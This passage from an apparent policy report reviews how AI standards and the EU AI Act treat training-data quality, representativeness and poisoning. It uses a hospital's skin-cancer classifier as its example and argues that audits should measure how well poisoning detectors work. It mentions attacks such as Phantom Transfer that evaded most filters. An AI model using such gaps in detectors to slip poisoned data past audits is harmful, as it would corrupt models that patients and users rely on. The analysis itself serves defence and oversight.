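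The criterion describes diversity as ensuring that the data "represents a variety of data points". Even the hospital group's first dataset, with 97% of its photographs from one hospital, might fit that description. The next criterion, 63, is more useful to an auditor in one respect, because it calls for data that meets quality criteria established earlier and so gives the auditor a reason to ask when the agency set its thresholds.

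### ISO standards

Two sets of international standards are relevant, and both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Its annex includes controls for acquiring and preparing data, checking its quality and recording its provenance. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the decision.

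Outside bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence about the organisation's processes, but it doesn't show that a particular dataset is sound. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to collect such certificates where they exist and to confirm that independent audits cover the training environments and data pipelines. Auditors need the second check because a certificate could cover only a different system, such as a customer-service chatbot.

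The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals more directly with the quality of data for machine learning. Part 2 defines quality characteristics, including balance, diversity and representativeness, and ways to measure them. Part 3 gives requirements and guidance for managing data quality. An organisation still has to decide which measures matter for its data and what results are good enough.

### NIST's draft overlays

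SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies use for their computer systems. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. The overlays for AI are still in development. On 20 October 2026, the project's name changed from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's earlier documents still use the old name.

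NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. But the project page, last updated in October, lists nothing newer than an outline from January. For organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, the outline proposes controls that include provenance, integrity, input validation and restricting inputs to trusted sources (NIST, 2026). It names these four but doesn't yet explain how to apply them to training data.

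NIST describes a control for quality metrics, which can include acceptable levels of trust and reliability for the training data, as benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. It wouldn't expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails these metrics. However, each organisation would define its own metrics, so the control wouldn't guarantee any particular level of protection.

### Data rules in the EU AI Act

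The EU AI Act's detailed rules on training data apply only to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under EU product law.

The hospital group's skin-cancer classifier would probably be high-risk if the group sold it as a medical device that needs such an assessment. The phone company's customer-service assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk. Articles 10 and 15 wouldn't apply directly to the carmaker's classifier, because the Act leaves most requirements for AI in road vehicles to the EU's vehicle rules.

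Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the people the system will affect, and the data must reflect the setting where the system will operate. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must also address the data's origin, preparation, possible biases and gaps.

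The Act gives no formula for "sufficiently representative". The hospital group could show an auditor its target mix of hospitals and its 0.05 limit on the distance from that target. It would also need to explain where the target came from and why 0.05 is close enough. If it deliberately included extra melanomas, it should explain that choice too.

Checking for bias may require sensitive information such as ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to let providers of high-risk systems use such information when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Article 4a, official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, record their reasons, and delete the information once they have corrected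 the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 4a replaces a similar rule in Article 10 and extends the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI without developing it. It doesn't require these additional groups to look for bias.

Article 4a also requires that other parties have no access to the sensitive information. This could prevent a private auditor from repeating the hospital group's skin-tone checks on individual patients. The Act does let notified bodies, which carry out official assessments, examine training data where necessary, but it isn't obvious from the text how that right fits with the ban on access.

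Article 15 explicitly covers data poisoning. Providers must have technical measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Under the 2026 amendments, systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions in that law. This wouldn't help the hospital group, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

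### When the rules apply

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but different parts apply from different dates. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The July amendments, which the law firm Cooley reports took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 December 2027 |
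| Systems built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives both dates, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the first date is now in Article 113. As of December 2026, neither group has to comply with Articles 10 and 15 yet.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists late technical standards as one reason complying with the Act had become harder than expected. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the requirements that standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have this legal effect by itself.

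### Documents that providers must keep

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market. Annex IV lists what it must contain. For training data, this includes provenance, main characteristics, selection, labelling and cleaning methods (the annex gives outlier detection as an example). The documentation must also contain signed and dated test reports for the system. A validation report could supply much of the material about data, but not everything the annex requires.

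Smaller companies can provide the same elements on a simplified form, which the European Commission must create. The 2026 amendments require notified bodies to accept this form and extend it to firms slightly above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized companies. Companies that use the form must still meet the data requirements.

Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market or into service. If the hospital group launches its classifier on 1 September 2028, it has to keep the documents until 1 September 2038. Article 18 doesn't require the group to keep every training photograph for that long, so the group can delete skin-tone data when Article 4a requires it and keep the overall results of the bias check. Software may not run after ten years, so the report needs enough explanation for someone to understand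 the results without repeating the checks.

### The public summary for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 53 to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, whether or not anyone uses their model in a high-risk system. The summary must follow a template from the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

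The summary describes where the data came from, such as public datasets, scraped websites and user data. It can help copyright holders find out whether a developer may have used their work. It doesn't have to report how varied the data was or what share of poisoned records a filter caught, so it can't replace a validation report. Many of these developers must also prepare private documentation for regulators, covering the provenance of their data and how they cleaned it.

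### Having a check and knowing how well it works

None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate for poisoned records, and few come close to asking for a measured one:

| Text | Status | Unusual or poisoned data | Diversity or representativeness | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance: AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Voluntary guidance | DSP-21 and DSP-23 | DSP-24 | Not required |
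| MITRE: ATLAS | Voluntary guidance | Sanitising training data | Not in the entries on data | Not required |
| *Statement 17*: Criterion 62 | Government standard for Australian agencies | Outlier detection | Diversity | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | General controls on data quality | General controls on data quality | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary standard | General measures of data quality | Specific measures | No minimum for poisoning |
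| NIST: overlays | Draft guidance | Input validation and monitoring | Not in the outline | Possible, if the organisation chooses it as a metric |
| EU AI Act | Law | Article 15 | Article 10 | Not required |

The joint agency guidance and the OWASP scheme are voluntary too, and neither sets a minimum rate.

As a result, a good detector and a nearly useless one can both pass an audit. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model on program code and screens the code with KillBadCode, which caught every poisoned snippet in its tests. Another screens chat data with a filter like those that caught less than 6% of the records in the Phantom Transfer attack. Both can show the auditor an automated tool that looks for anomalies.

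The AI Controls Matrix calls for metrics in some areas, such as the "adversarial flag rate" for application security. But a count of alarms doesn't show what share of attacks was detected. If a poisoning filter flags nothing, the data may be clean or the filter may have missed the poisoned examples.

For privacy, auditors check that companies track measures such as epsilon. This number comes from differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

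*P*(result with a person's data) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(same result without it)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including one patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, whatever an attacker tries. A detection rate has no such guarantee because it depends on the kind of poison. This is probably the best argument for flexible wording in regulations. If a regulator required a 95% detection rate, a company using AutoDetect could pass easily by testing it only on large patches.

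A requirement to run specific tests could become outdated before it applied. The AI Act became law in 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems don't start until late 2027. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures because the technology and the rules change rapidly. Training data also varies widely, and a test designed for photographs makes little sense for loan records. A small company that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 records may be unable to afford the tests that a large developer can run.

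Flexible wording gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest tool that fits the description. It also makes suppliers impossible for customers to compare, since each can truthfully claim to screen for poisoning. The difficulty of choosing one minimum detection rate doesn't justify exempting companies from measurement altogether. The AI Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but these requirements don't extend to the detectors that screen training data.

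A rule could require a measurement without setting a pass mark. NIST's catalogue already has controls with blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans for vulnerabilities. A control on poisoning could require an organisation to test its detector on a stated number of deliberately poisoned records of stated kinds, then report what share of them the detector caught and what share of clean records it flagged.

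The hospital group might report that its detector caught all 300 photographs with a visible patch but only 15 of 300 with faint changes to the pixels. The first result puts the upper limit on the miss rate for visible patches at about 1%. The second shows that the detector is unreliable for subtle poison. Publishing the full details could help an attacker, so the group might show them only to auditors and regulators.

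An auditor may be able to ask for such a test under the existing rules. DSP-21 requires companies to "define, implement and evaluate" their measures against poisoning, although the ten auditing steps that follow don't mention a detection rate. If a company has never tested its detector on known bad records, the auditor can reasonably question whether the company has evaluated it.
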